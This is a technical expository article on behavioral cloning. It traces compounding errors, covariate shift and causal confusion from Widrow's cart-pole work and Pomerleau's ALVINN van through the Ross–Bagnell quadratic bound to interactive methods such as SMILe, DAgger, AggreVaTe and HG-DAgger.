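# Compounding errors, covariate shift and causal confusion in behavioral cloning

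## Behavioral cloning and its first failures (1964 to 1991)

Behavioral cloning trains a machine to act by copying someone who already performs the task. Engineers record what a demonstrator observed and did, train a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation, then let the model's predictions control the machine. It is the simplest kind of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn from demonstrations. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, presents it as the first of three foundational approaches. Engineers have applied it to cars, robot arms and language models.

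A model that steers a van determines what the van's camera will show next, whereas an ordinary predictive model, such as one that forecasts the weather, does not influence what it predicts. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop between perception and action, and treats it as basic to any autonomous robot. A small error by a cloned driver can therefore carry the van to a spot where the demonstrator never was, and for which the model has no examples. Recordings also contain cues that accompany the demonstrator's actions without causing them, and those cues may no longer indicate the right action once the model is driving.

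For a van driving on a road, the *state* is the van's situation at one moment, including its position, its heading and the bend ahead. An *observation*, such as a camera image, shows only part of the state, though much of the theory assumes that the controller sees the state directly. An *action* is what the controller does at that moment, here choosing a steering direction. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that maps each observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The *expert*, π*, is the human or program that demonstrates the task, not necessarily optimally. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on, and the *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in the task. At 25 decisions a second, a five-minute drive has a horizon of 7,500.

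*Supervised learning* fits a model to examples that pair an input with the right output. Behavioral cloning applies it to the expert's recorded trajectories: cut them into N pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ) and choose the policy that minimizes the average error

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the policy's output lies from the expert's action. Once the trajectories are in pieces, their order no longer matters. Training treats each pair as a separate exercise and ignores the fact that one steering decision led to the next picture.

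Behavioral cloning goes back at least to 1964, the date Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* gives for "Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems", by Widrow and F. W. Smith. Their problem was to balance a pole on a moving cart. Widrow's learning device was the Adaline. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) explains that an Adaline multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. According to course slides from Harvey Mudd College, the Adaline received the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole while an existing controller did the balancing, and training adjusted the weights until the Adaline produced the right force itself. In the abstract of a companion paper, *Pattern Recognition and Adaptive Control*, Widrow drew the general lesson that when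 the state is represented as a pattern, learning to make control decisions becomes the same as learning to classify patterns. This equivalence makes behavioral cloning appealing, but it also leads to trouble, because a controller's decisions affect which state it receives next, which is not normally true of a classifier and its patterns.

### ALVINN and the simulated roads

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built a neural network to steer the Navlab, a modified Chevy van carrying a video camera, a laser range finder and several computers. This system made the trouble with behavioral cloning apparent. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes the first version, whose name stands for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network.

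The network had 1,217 inputs: a 30 × 32 grid for the video image, an 8 × 32 grid for the range finder's readings, and a single unit indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs. One output indicated the road's relative brightness in the current image, and the other 45 represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The training target was a hill of activation across nine neighboring steering units, peaking at the curvature that would bring the van to the center of the road 7 meters ahead.

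Pomerleau trained this version without a human driver, using computer-generated images because he judged it too laborious to collect real ones under enough conditions. He wrote a program that drew roads and trained the network on 1,200 of its pictures by back-propagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights to reduce its output error. Nearly 200 parameters governed the pictures, including the width and curvature of the road, the shadows, and the van's position relative to the road's center. The van's position matters because the program varied it at random, so the training set already included views from a van out of position, each paired with the steering that would bring it back.

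Pomerleau tested the network in two ways before using it to drive the van. On new simulated images, it came within two units of the correct direction about 90% of the time. He then had it steer along a simulated road, which it followed for several miles without straying. He called this the more informative test. Researchers now call scoring predictions on recorded data *open-loop* evaluation, and scoring what happens when the policy acts *closed-loop* evaluation. The network drove the real Navlab along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second, in sunny fall weather.

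Generating a set of simulated road pictures took about six hours of computer time, and simulating multi-lane or off-road driving would have required a far more elaborate program. Simulated roads could also differ from real ones in ways that affected driving. In 1991, Pomerleau reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a network trained on simulated roads with gentler curves than the test road had trouble when it reached a sharp curve.

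### Why a good driver is an incomplete teacher

His alternative was to train "on the fly". A person drives the van, and the network trains on each camera image with the person's current steering direction as the target. This is behavioral cloning in the full sense. Before trying it, Pomerleau warned in the 1989 paper that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, and that the network would also need examples of returning to the center after a mistake.

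A competent driver stays near the center of the lane, so on a straight road nearly every recorded example pairs an image of a centered road with a straight steering wheel. None pairs an image of an off-center road with the turn that would correct it. Better drivers produce even less varied data. Having the driver swerve on purpose would supply the missing examples, but it would also add the swerves themselves to the data as actions to imitate.

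Pomerleau used software to make the missing pictures, turning each camera image into 14 altered copies that showed the road as it would look from a van in a slightly different place. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a paper for the 1990 NIPS conference, combines random sideways shifts of up to 1.25 meters with random rotations of up to 6 degrees. The 1991 paper uses only shifts, seven to each side in steps of a quarter of a meter. Because near objects move across the view more than distant ones when the viewpoint changes, the software moved the pixels at the bottom of the picture, which show nearby ground, further than those at the top.

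The driver never steered from the positions shown in the altered pictures, so Pomerleau computed the labels for them from a simple steering model. He took the point that the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead, and defined the correct action as the one that would bring the displaced van to the same point. Suppose that the point is 7 meters straight ahead, the distance he had used for the simulated roads, and that the altered picture shows the view from 1 meter further right. The point is now 7 meters ahead and 1 meter to the left. A circular arc that starts along the van's heading passes through a point ℓ ahead and y to the side if its radius is (ℓ² + y²)/2y. The label is therefore a left turn with a radius of 50/2 = 25 meters. How good these labels are depends on whether a human in the displaced position would head for the same point.

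Long runs of nearly identical images also caused problems. After a few minutes of straight road near the end of a drive, the network would forget what it had learned about curves and steer straight everywhere. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 examples and trained on all of them at each cycle, replacing 15 with the newest image and its 14 copies. In the 1990 version, each new example replaced an old one with a similar steering direction, so a stretch of straight road could not displace the examples of curves. The 1991 version dropped the ten examples on which the network's error was lowest, plus five at random. The random removals helped clear out examples in which the driver had steered wrongly. The network could never fit those, so they would have accumulated if only well-learned examples were dropped.

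The on-the-fly network was also much smaller, with 960 video inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs. It learned a road in about 50 cycles, or five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour, which implies that about 50 real camera images and 700 altered ones were enough. It then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, over stretches of up to half a mile on dirt roads, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Pomerleau (1993), in *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving*, reports a speed of 55 miles per hour for a later version.

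These results are only indirect evidence that the altered images helped. Neither the 1990 nor the 1991 paper reports a drive by a network trained without them, so the case for them rests on the argument about the centered driver and on the fact that the van stayed on the road. The argument has held up well. Later engineers got similar views from cameras mounted to the left and right, and others added recoveries to the demonstrations in other ways.

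### Two distributions of states

The argument has an exact form. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and dₜ(s) for the probability that a van under policy π is in state s at step t. Then

dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ dₜ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

The average of dₜ over the H steps is the policy's *state distribution*, written d^π for the learner and d^π* for the expert. Both drive the same van on the same road from the same starting place, so they share the starting distribution and P. The equation also contains the policy, which differs between them. If the learner steers differently from the expert at step t, it will generally be in a different place at step t + 1. Training makes the error small on average over d^π*, but the quality of the learner's driving depends on the error over d^π.

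Statisticians use the term *covariate shift* when the distribution of a model's inputs changes but the correct response to each input stays the same. The straying van is an example. A van one meter right of center should steer left however it got there, and only the frequency of such images has changed.

In a toy example, a straight road has two positions, center and off-center, and two cloned drivers each make a wrong turn at the center 1% of the time. One always steers back as soon as it is off-center. The other has no examples of that position, so it holds the wheel straight and stays there. After 100 steps, the driver that recovers has about a 99% chance of being at the center, while the other has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of still being there. The expert never left the center, so both drivers have the same error on the expert's states, and no open-loop score on the expert's recordings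 could distinguish them.

This is called *compounding error*. Each mistake makes later ones more likely, so the error during execution is higher than the error on the expert's states would suggest. Theorists later showed that, in the worst case, the total error can grow with the square of the horizon.

### Drift and novelty

A cloned policy can meet unfamiliar inputs for two reasons, and remedies for one often do nothing for the other. In *drift*, the learner's own errors carry it away from the expert's states. In *externally imposed novelty*, the world changes between training and use, through a new road, different weather or a new task. One can tell them apart by imagining the expert driving at test time instead of the learner. If the unfamiliar inputs disappear, the learner's driving was producing them. If they continue, the change lies outside the learner, and even a flawless copy of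 the expert's recorded behavior would have met it.

The van straying from the center is a case of drift, and the sharp curve that had no counterpart on the simulated roads is a case of novelty. Pomerleau reported a third failure in 1990, which began as novelty. He trained a network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in the direction of training, but in the other direction it swerved from side to side, though it stayed on the road. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found that they detected the road itself only weakly and relied heavily on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. The two kinds of shift reinforced each other, because turning the van around was an outside change and each swerve then altered the next image.

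The altered images could not have prevented this. In all 14 copies the ditch moves with the road and stays on the right, so its position predicts the correct steering as reliably as before. Pomerleau advised training on a wide enough range of situations that such temporary patterns no longer reliably predict the steering. That is sound advice, but someone has to know which situations to include, and he discovered the network's reliance on the ditch only after the van had begun to swerve.

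*Causal confusion* is a cloned policy's reliance on something that correlates with the expert's action but does not cause it. The ditch is an early example, assuming that the driver was steering by the road. The example that later made the problem well known is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Pomerleau anticipated a similar problem in 1989. His network had an input for the road's brightness in the previous image and an output for its brightness in the current one. The two almost always matched, so the network could have scored well by copying the input to the output without using the image. He prevented this by feeding that input random values early in training, and later networks did not have that input at all.

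## The quadratic bound on compounding errors (2006 to 2010)

Pomerleau's argument about the centered driver explains why a cloned driver drifts, but not how much the drift can hurt its performance. Two decades later, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved that the performance gap between a cloned policy and the expert can grow with the square of the horizon.

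Their theorem needs a measure of cost. Let C(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a van it might be 1 for every step off the road and 0 otherwise. J(π) is the expected total cost of running policy π for H steps. Let ε be the probability that π picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the expert's state distribution d^π*. An engineer can estimate ε open-loop, from fresh recordings of the expert. The theorem is

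J(π) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε.

The theorem allows a cloned policy up to H²ε mistakes, which is H times the average number that a classifier with error rate ε makes over H independent examples. It holds for any cost between 0 and 1, which is useful because the learner often sees only the demonstrations and never the true costs, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The expert doesn't have to perform well, since the theorem only compares the learner with the expert.

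### The proof

Suppose the expert always chooses the same action in a given state. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert in the state the expert occupies at step t. The average of these H probabilities is ε, so they add up to Hε.

Until its first error, the learner takes the same actions as the expert. If both start in the same state and the same chance events (a gust of wind, a bump) affect both, they visit the same states and accumulate the same cost up to that point. To make its first error at step t, the learner must therefore disagree with the expert in the state the expert would be in at step t. The probability that the first error happens at step t is at most εₜ.

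After a first error at step t, the proof assumes the worst. There are H − t + 1 steps left, counting step t itself. Each costs the learner at most 1 and the expert at least 0, so the error adds at most H − t + 1 to the total. Multiplying the chance of each first error by the steps left to suffer from it, and adding up, gives

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σₜ εₜ(H − t + 1) ≤ H Σₜ εₜ = H²ε.

One factor of H comes from the number of opportunities to make a first error, and the other from the number of steps that a first error can spoil. Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, a lecture at Heidelberg University, derives the same sum by going through the steps in order. At each step, he assigns the full cost of 1 if the learner has already erred, which has probability at most the sum of the earlier εₜ.

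The second inequality in the proof treats every error as if it came at the first step, so it is loose unless they all do. If errors are equally likely at every step, the middle expression equals εH(H + 1)/2, about half the final bound of H²ε.

### A driver that never recovers

The driver from the earlier toy example, which holds the wheel straight once it is off-center, shows how the cost adds up. Suppose that it errs with probability ε at each step on the center line and pays 1 for each step off it. The expert pays nothing. The learner pays at step t unless it has made no error in t steps, so its expected total cost is

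Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ], with t running from 1 to H.

For a driver that is right 99.9% of the time (ε = 0.001), this comes to about 4.9 lost steps over 100 steps and about 368 over 1,000. Making the task ten times longer therefore multiplies the number of lost steps by about 75. If each error affected only one step, the totals would be 0.1 and 1. With compounding, the number of lost steps grows almost quadratically while Hε is small, then more slowly because it cannot exceed H.

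The theorem's bounds for the two horizons are 10 and 1,000. The first is about twice the true cost. The second is *vacuous*, because even a policy that errs at every one of 1,000 steps has a cost of at most 1,000. The bound is vacuous whenever ε is at least 1/H. For the five-minute drive, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the learner errs less than once in 7,500 decisions on the expert's states. Guaranteeing that it spends at most 1% more of the drive off the road than the expert does would require an error rate of about one in 750,000.

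### Problems that reach the bound

A loose proof could have produced the square by accident. Two small problems show that it did not.

Kääriäinen published the older one in 2006, for a program that labels a sequence one item at a time. Sokolov works through a simplified version in which every label is 0 or 1 and all the correct labels in a sequence are the same. The classifier predicts each label with the help of the one before. During training it receives the correct previous label and errs with probability ε. At test time it receives its own previous prediction, and it tends to stick to that, right or wrong. With probability ε it switches, which turns a right label into a wrong one or a wrong one into a right one. If the first label is correct, the chance of being wrong t steps later is

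½[1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ].

For small ε this is about tε, so the chance of being wrong rises steadily along the sequence. Over H predictions after the first, the expected number of mistakes is about εH(H + 1)/2. Over very long sequences half the labels are wrong, which is no better than chance. In this example the program can recover from an error, but only by making a second one.

Ross and Bagnell built a decision problem with three states that reaches the H²ε bound exactly. The expert starts in s₀, moves to s₁ and stays there, never visiting s₂. The learner imitates the expert perfectly in s₁ but makes the wrong choice in s₀ with probability Hε. Since the expert spends only one step out of H in s₀, the learner's average error on the expert's states is Hε × 1/H = ε, as required. The wrong choice leads to s₂, where the learner has no examples and keeps choosing the wrong action until the end. The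 learner therefore makes H mistakes with probability Hε and none otherwise, for an expected total of H²ε.

With ε = 0.001, the extra costs compare as follows:

| Problem | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each error costs one step | 0.1 | 1 |
| Label sequence | 4.7 | 284 |
| Driver that never recovers | 4.9 | 368 |
| Three-state problem | 10 | 1,000 |
| The bound, H²ε | 10 | 1,000 |

Although the three-state problem is artificial, it illustrates a practical difficulty with average error rates, which don't show where the errors fall. At H = 100, the learner gets the only decision that matters wrong 10% of the time, but still scores 99.9% on the expert's recordings because the other 99 decisions are easy.

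### Random experts and discounted rewards

The proof above relied on an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation. People do not. A driver may pass an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next. Working at the same time as Ross and Bagnell, Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, allowed for experts who choose at random. They count rewards instead of costs, with at most R_max per step, and assume an error rate of at most ε at every step, where an error now means failing to match the action that the expert happened to take. They show that the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

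2√ε H² R_max.

To derive the bound, they call a state good if the expert picks the learner's action in it with probability at least 1 − δ, and bad otherwise. If the learner's error rate is ε, the expert spends at most a fraction ε/δ of its time in bad states. The loss from the expert's occasional other choices in good states is at most δH²R_max, and the loss from bad states is at most (ε/δ)H²R_max. The sum of these two limits is smallest when δ = √ε, which gives the bound. If the expert is deterministic, the first loss is zero and one of their lemmas gives εH²R_max, the same result as Ross and Bagnell's.

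Because of the square root, the bound for random experts is vacuous at H = 100 unless ε is below one in 40,000, while the bound for deterministic experts requires only one in 100. Much of the measured error may be harmless, though. Syed and Schapire imagine an optimal expert who tosses a coin between two equally good actions in every state. Any deterministic learner disagrees with this expert at least half the time, even if it performs optimally. They therefore prove a second bound, 4εH³R_max plus the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible policy. If the expert is nearly optimal, halving the error rate halves this bound on the loss, whereas halving the first bound requires cutting the error rate to a quarter. They conclude that good experts are easier to imitate and require fewer demonstrations.

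The second bound has an extra factor of H, but for an optimal expert both bounds are vacuous until the error rate falls to 1/(4H²), and below that rate the second is smaller. Neither bound is useful for the coin-tossing expert that motivated the second, because an error rate of one half is far too high.

The square also appears in tasks with no fixed end. There, theorists usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which acts as the horizon: γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, bound the gap between the expert and the clone by

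2R_max/(1 − γ)² × D,

where D is the distance between their action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. For deterministic policies, D is simply the error rate. The horizon enters twice, as before. Disagreements about actions change which states the learner visits later, and the accumulated effect contributes one factor of 1/(1 − γ). Adding up the rewards over the whole run contributes the other.

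A year later, Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, gave an example with a start state and two states that the policy can never leave. The example shows that the quadratic dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. They also bounded the gap in terms of the amount of data instead of the error rate. For a deterministic expert, and a learner choosing from a finite set of policies that includes the expert's own, the bound is proportional to 1/(m(1 − γ)²), where m is the number of recorded examples. Doubling the effective horizon thus requires four times as many examples to keep the same guarantee.

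### How far the bound applies

H²ε is a worst-case bound, and the driver that steers back to the center stays far below it. Over 100 steps at an error rate of 1%, that driver accumulates a loss of about 1, and the one that never recovers accumulates about 37. The bound is 100 for both because it assumes nothing about what the learner does away from the expert's states and counts the maximum loss for every step there.

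The length of the task may also be the wrong value for H. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends treating H as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can keep causing problems. If a steering error stops mattering after two seconds, H for the five-minute drive is closer to 50 steps than 7,500. Later work makes this idea precise with the recoverability constant, the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards.

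The theorem also takes ε as given, so it applies to any policy with that error rate, however it came about. The examples showing that the bound is tight establish only that some such policies do badly. They don't establish whether behavioral cloning would produce one from a given number of demonstrations, a question that Foster, Block and Misra, among others, later reopened in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Finally, counting errors makes sense when there are a few distinct actions, but a steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly. With continuous actions, the loss from small deviations can even grow exponentially.

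Compounding errors also matter in practice. Bagnell describes training a linear model to steer in *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, from screen images and a person's steering. The clone left the track three or four times per lap. Overfitting was not the cause, since the error on held-out recordings was close to the training error, and more demonstrations did not fix the problem. A linear model was also capable of driving the course. Drift is therefore the most likely explanation, although counting failures per lap does not test whether the cost grows with the square of the horizon.

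### Forward training and SMILe

Collecting examples of every possible situation would remove the gap in the training data, but there are far too many possible images, and Bagnell adds that the learner may be unable to represent any policy that handles them all well. The data only needs to cover the situations the learner actually gets into, but these depend on the policy, which does not exist until training is over.

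Ross and Bagnell proposed two ways around this. Both require the expert to stay involved during training, so they are early forms of *interactive imitation*, in which the expert labels states that the learner has reached.

The *Forward* algorithm trains a separate policy for each time step. The first learns from the expert's actions at the start of the task, as in ordinary behavioral cloning. To train the second, the learner runs the first policy for one step and the expert then takes over, so the second policy learns what the expert does in the states that the first leads to. The third learns from the expert's actions after the first two have run, and so on up to step H. In a driving task, for example, if the first policy tends to veer right, the second is trained on states where the car has drifted right and learns the expert's correction.

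Each policy therefore encounters the same distribution of states in use as in training. The error rate ε is now measured on the states the learner visits, so the expected number of disagreements with the expert is Hε. Ross and colleagues show that if one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uHε. When the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with H. If a mistake is irreparable, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as H and the bound is quadratic again.

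Forward is hard to use on long tasks. The five-minute drive would need 7,500 policies, trained one after another, and stopping training early would leave the later steps without a policy.

*SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) avoids this by building a single mixture of policies that is used at every step. At first, the expert makes all the decisions. In each round, the current mixture performs the task, a new policy learns to copy the expert in the states the mixture visits, and a small share of the decisions passes from the expert to the new policy. In round n, that share is α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. With α = 0.1, the expert makes 90% of the decisions after one round, 81% after two and less than 10% after 22. Because the mixture changes gradually, each new policy trains in states close to those the next mixture will reach. Training can stop after any round by removing the expert and scaling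 up the learned policies' shares so that they add up to 1.

To guarantee nearly linear growth on some classes of problems, the step size α must be on the order of 1/H² and the number of rounds on the order of H² log H. Ignoring constants, that is about 46,000 rounds for a task of 100 steps. The final controller also chooses at random among all the accumulated policies, including the poor early ones, and Ross and colleagues warn that it may be unstable.

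Ross and Bagnell tested their approach on *Super Tux Kart* with a human expert and on a *Mario Bros.* game with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. They report that it performed better than standard supervised training in both games. Their next algorithm, DAgger, kept the interaction with the expert but produced a single deterministic policy.

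## DAgger and other interactive methods (from 2010)

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains a policy on the expert's responses to situations the learner reached. The learner performs the task, the expert indicates the right action at every step, and the next policy trains on all the responses collected so far. Most later interactive methods keep this loop but change who is in control during data collection.

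### The algorithm

Ross and colleagues start with an empty dataset D and an arbitrary policy π̂₁. Each round i, from 1 to N, has five steps:

1. Mix the expert and the current policy: πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ.
2. Run πᵢ on the task for H steps, one or more times.
3. Pair every state it visited with the expert's action there, giving Dᵢ = {(s, π*(s))}.
4. Add Dᵢ to D.
5. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D.

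After the last round, they keep whichever policy does best in validation.

The mixing weight βᵢ is the probability that the expert's action, rather than the learner's, controls the system at a given step. It affects only which states are visited, since the expert always provides the labels. With β₁ = 1, the expert controls every step of the first round, which is ordinary behavioral cloning. After that, β can drop to 0 immediately or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. A gradual decline can help because the first few policies make many mistakes and may spend their time in states that a better policy would never visit. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

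Where SMILe kept every old policy, DAgger keeps the old data, so it can discard the old policies.

### Why the policies settle

Each policy trains on states that earlier policies reached, but then reaches different states when it runs. A clone that drifts right might learn to steer left, overcorrect, and end up on the left side of the road, where it has no examples either. This doesn't go on forever because the data accumulates across rounds. If the batches are equal in size, the newest one makes up only a twentieth of the data by round 20, so it has a limited effect on the policy.

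Ross and colleagues make this precise using *online learning*, a theory of repeated decisions. In each round, the learner commits to a policy and only then finds out the loss function for that round, which an adversary may have chosen. Its average *regret* is the gap between its own losses and those of the best single policy in hindsight:

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π).

A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the losses are.

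To apply this to imitation, let ℓᵢ(π) be the error of policy π on the states that π̂ᵢ visits, ignoring the mixing with the expert. Then ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) is the error of the i-th policy on its own states, which is what matters when it drives. Let ε_N be the second term in the formula, the error of the best single policy on the data from all the rounds, and let γ_N be the regret. The policies' errors on their own states then average at most ε_N + γ_N. At least one policy is as good as the average, so its error on its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N.

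Training on all past data is a standard online algorithm called Follow-the-Leader. It has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward like a bowl around a single minimum. With unlimited data in every round, the number of rounds needed to make γ_N negligible then grows roughly in proportion to H, compared with H² log H for SMILe. With only a few runs per round, the basic analysis requires on the order of H² rounds, though Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would reduce this to about H.

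The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss. A linear controller trained on squared error with a penalty on large weights meets this condition, but a deep neural network does not, so the theorem does not directly cover most of the systems people have since trained with DAgger. The guarantee also weakens as ε_N grows. If no policy available to the learner can match the expert on all the accumulated states, including the awkward ones from early rounds, DAgger can have no regret and still drive badly.

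### The recoverability constant

The cost of the remaining mistakes depends on the recoverability constant, μ, which is the u in the bound for the Forward algorithm. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert finish the task. Then μ is the smallest number for which

Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π*(s)) ≤ μ

for every action, at every step, in every state that the learner can reach.

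The Forward bound holds for any policy, as long as ε is its error rate on its own states. To derive it, imagine handing over control partway through the task. Let Jₜ be the expected total cost when the learner takes the first t steps and the expert takes the rest. J₀ is then the expert's cost, J(π*), and J_H is the learner's, J(π). The gap between them is the sum of H small changes:

J(π) − J(π*) = Σₜ (Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁).

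The two runs behind each change are almost identical. In both, the learner drives up to step t and the expert drives after it, so only the action at step t can differ. If the learner picks the same action as the expert, the change is zero. Otherwise it is at most μ. Let εₜ be the probability that they disagree at step t, in the states that the learner has reached by then, and let ε be the average of these probabilities. Then

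J(π) − J(π*) ≤ μ Σₜ εₜ = μHε.

The toy driver that holds the wheel straight once it is off-center illustrates the new ε. Its error rate is 1% on the expert's states, but over 100 steps it disagrees with the expert 37% of the time on its own states, because it is wrong at every step after its first mistake. The expert could steer back at once, so μ is 1, and the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.37 = 37 lost steps, which is exactly how many the driver loses.

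If a steering error on the five-minute drive adds at most 50 steps off the road when the expert then takes over, the learner needs an error rate of at most one in 5,000 on its own states. This guarantees that it is off the road for at most 1% more of the drive than the expert. The quadratic bound required one in 750,000 for the same guarantee, though that rate was measured on the expert's states.

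Like Forward, DAgger has no advantage if μ is of order H, because μHε then grows like H²ε. Expert labels also don't help in states where recovery is impossible, such as the bottom of a cliff. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on the expert being able to repair mistakes. Theorists have since asked whether interaction is necessary for linear growth in H.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Star Track, a *Super Tux Kart* course that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A linear controller set the steering five times a second from a 25 × 19 pixel image. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. β was set to 0 after the first round, so the learned policy drove every later lap and the human expert's joystick movements were used only as labels.

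As in Bagnell's account, more demonstrations did not improve plain cloning, because the laps were all alike. After 20 rounds, SMILe still fell about twice a lap, partly because of its random mixture. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The methods used the same kind of controller and similar amounts of data, so the difference most likely comes from the source of the examples.

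In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings contained no examples of standing right next to an obstacle, and the cloned Mario often got stuck there. Under DAgger, Mario also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner then labeled those situations with the actions needed to get out.

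In the Mario experiment, DAgger beat SMILe and every tested setting of SEARN, an earlier algorithm by Daumé, Langford and Marcu that also mixes policies. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, Mario traveled 2,980 units on average when β dropped to 0 after the first round, and 3,030 when it halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional expert actions freed Mario when he was stuck and produced more varied data. The gain is small, and reducing β by only a tenth per round made learning much slower.

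The third test was reading handwritten words one letter at a time, with the previous letter as a clue. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained with the classifier's own guesses, reached 85.5%. Drift matters less here because a wrong guess changes the clue for the next letter but not its image. Language model developers use a similar idea called on-policy distillation.

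All three tests involved drift. DAgger does not address novelty, because it collects states only from its training environments. If Pomerleau's van had practiced in only one direction, the ditch would have been on the right in every round of data collection. However, the learner's own driving can break some misleading correlations, so researchers have also compared DAgger with other methods for reducing causal confusion.

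### When some mistakes are worse than others

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, so a terrible policy can score well. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a road along a cliff. Once a car has driven off the edge, the expert just holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore have a very low error rate on the states it visits.

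Their alternative, *AggreVaTe* (Aggregate Values to Imitate), records the consequences of actions. The learner controls the task until a randomly chosen step, where it tries some action. The expert then takes over and finishes the task, and the algorithm records the total cost from that step on, called the *cost-to-go*. The algorithm then trains the next policy on all the records so far to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. Driving off the cliff now gets a high cost-to-go, because even the expert does badly afterwards.

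After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most H times the average amount by which the best available policy's choices exceed the lowest possible cost-to-go. The bound has no separate μ because the training loss already accounts for how serious each mistake is. However, in its basic form, AggreVaTe gets only one training example from a whole run, whereas DAgger gets one per step. It also needs someone to try actions that may be bad, which is easier in a simulator than in the real world.

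The expert's cost-to-go is a poor guide when the expert is much more skilled than the learner can ever be. For example, a short, narrow road and a long, safe one might lead to the same place. The expert drives the narrow road without difficulty, so its cost-to-go there is low and AggreVaTe steers the learner toward that road. If no policy available to the learner can stay on it, the learner eventually falls off, even though it could have managed the safe road. Ross and Bagnell acknowledge this limitation. DAgger has the same weakness, since it would train the learner to copy the expert's turn onto the narrow road.

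### Who holds the controls

With a real vehicle, the two most immediate problems are safety and label quality. DAgger puts a half-trained policy in control and asks a person to keep steering as if they were driving. People normally steer by watching how the vehicle responds and adjusting, which they can't do when their steering has no effect.

Ross and another team ran into this problem in 2013 when they trained a drone to fly through a forest using a single camera. Zhang and Cho cite that work in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) for the observation that a human operator cannot drive well without feedback. They also mention that the drone team used forced manual takeovers to prevent crashes.

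Sharing control through β does not solve the problem. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that when the action at each step is chosen at random, with probability β of being the driver's, the vehicle responds to the driver only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the steering. Drivers often adapt by overcorrecting, and the learner then copies the overcorrections. Raising β gives the driver more control but brings the procedure closer to plain cloning.

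Their solution, *human-gated* DAgger, lets the human decide when to take over. The policy drives until the human sees it getting into trouble. The human then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. Only the human's actions during these takeovers go into the dataset, so every label comes from someone who is actually driving.

Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated two-lane road with parked cars about every 30 meters. Each method started with a policy cloned from 10,000 labeled steps, then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than either DAgger or further behavioral cloning. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as β fell from 0.85 to about 0.44. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering delay made the labels worse. The timing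 is consistent with this explanation, but the comparison does not isolate that cause because DAgger and HG-DAgger also collected different states.

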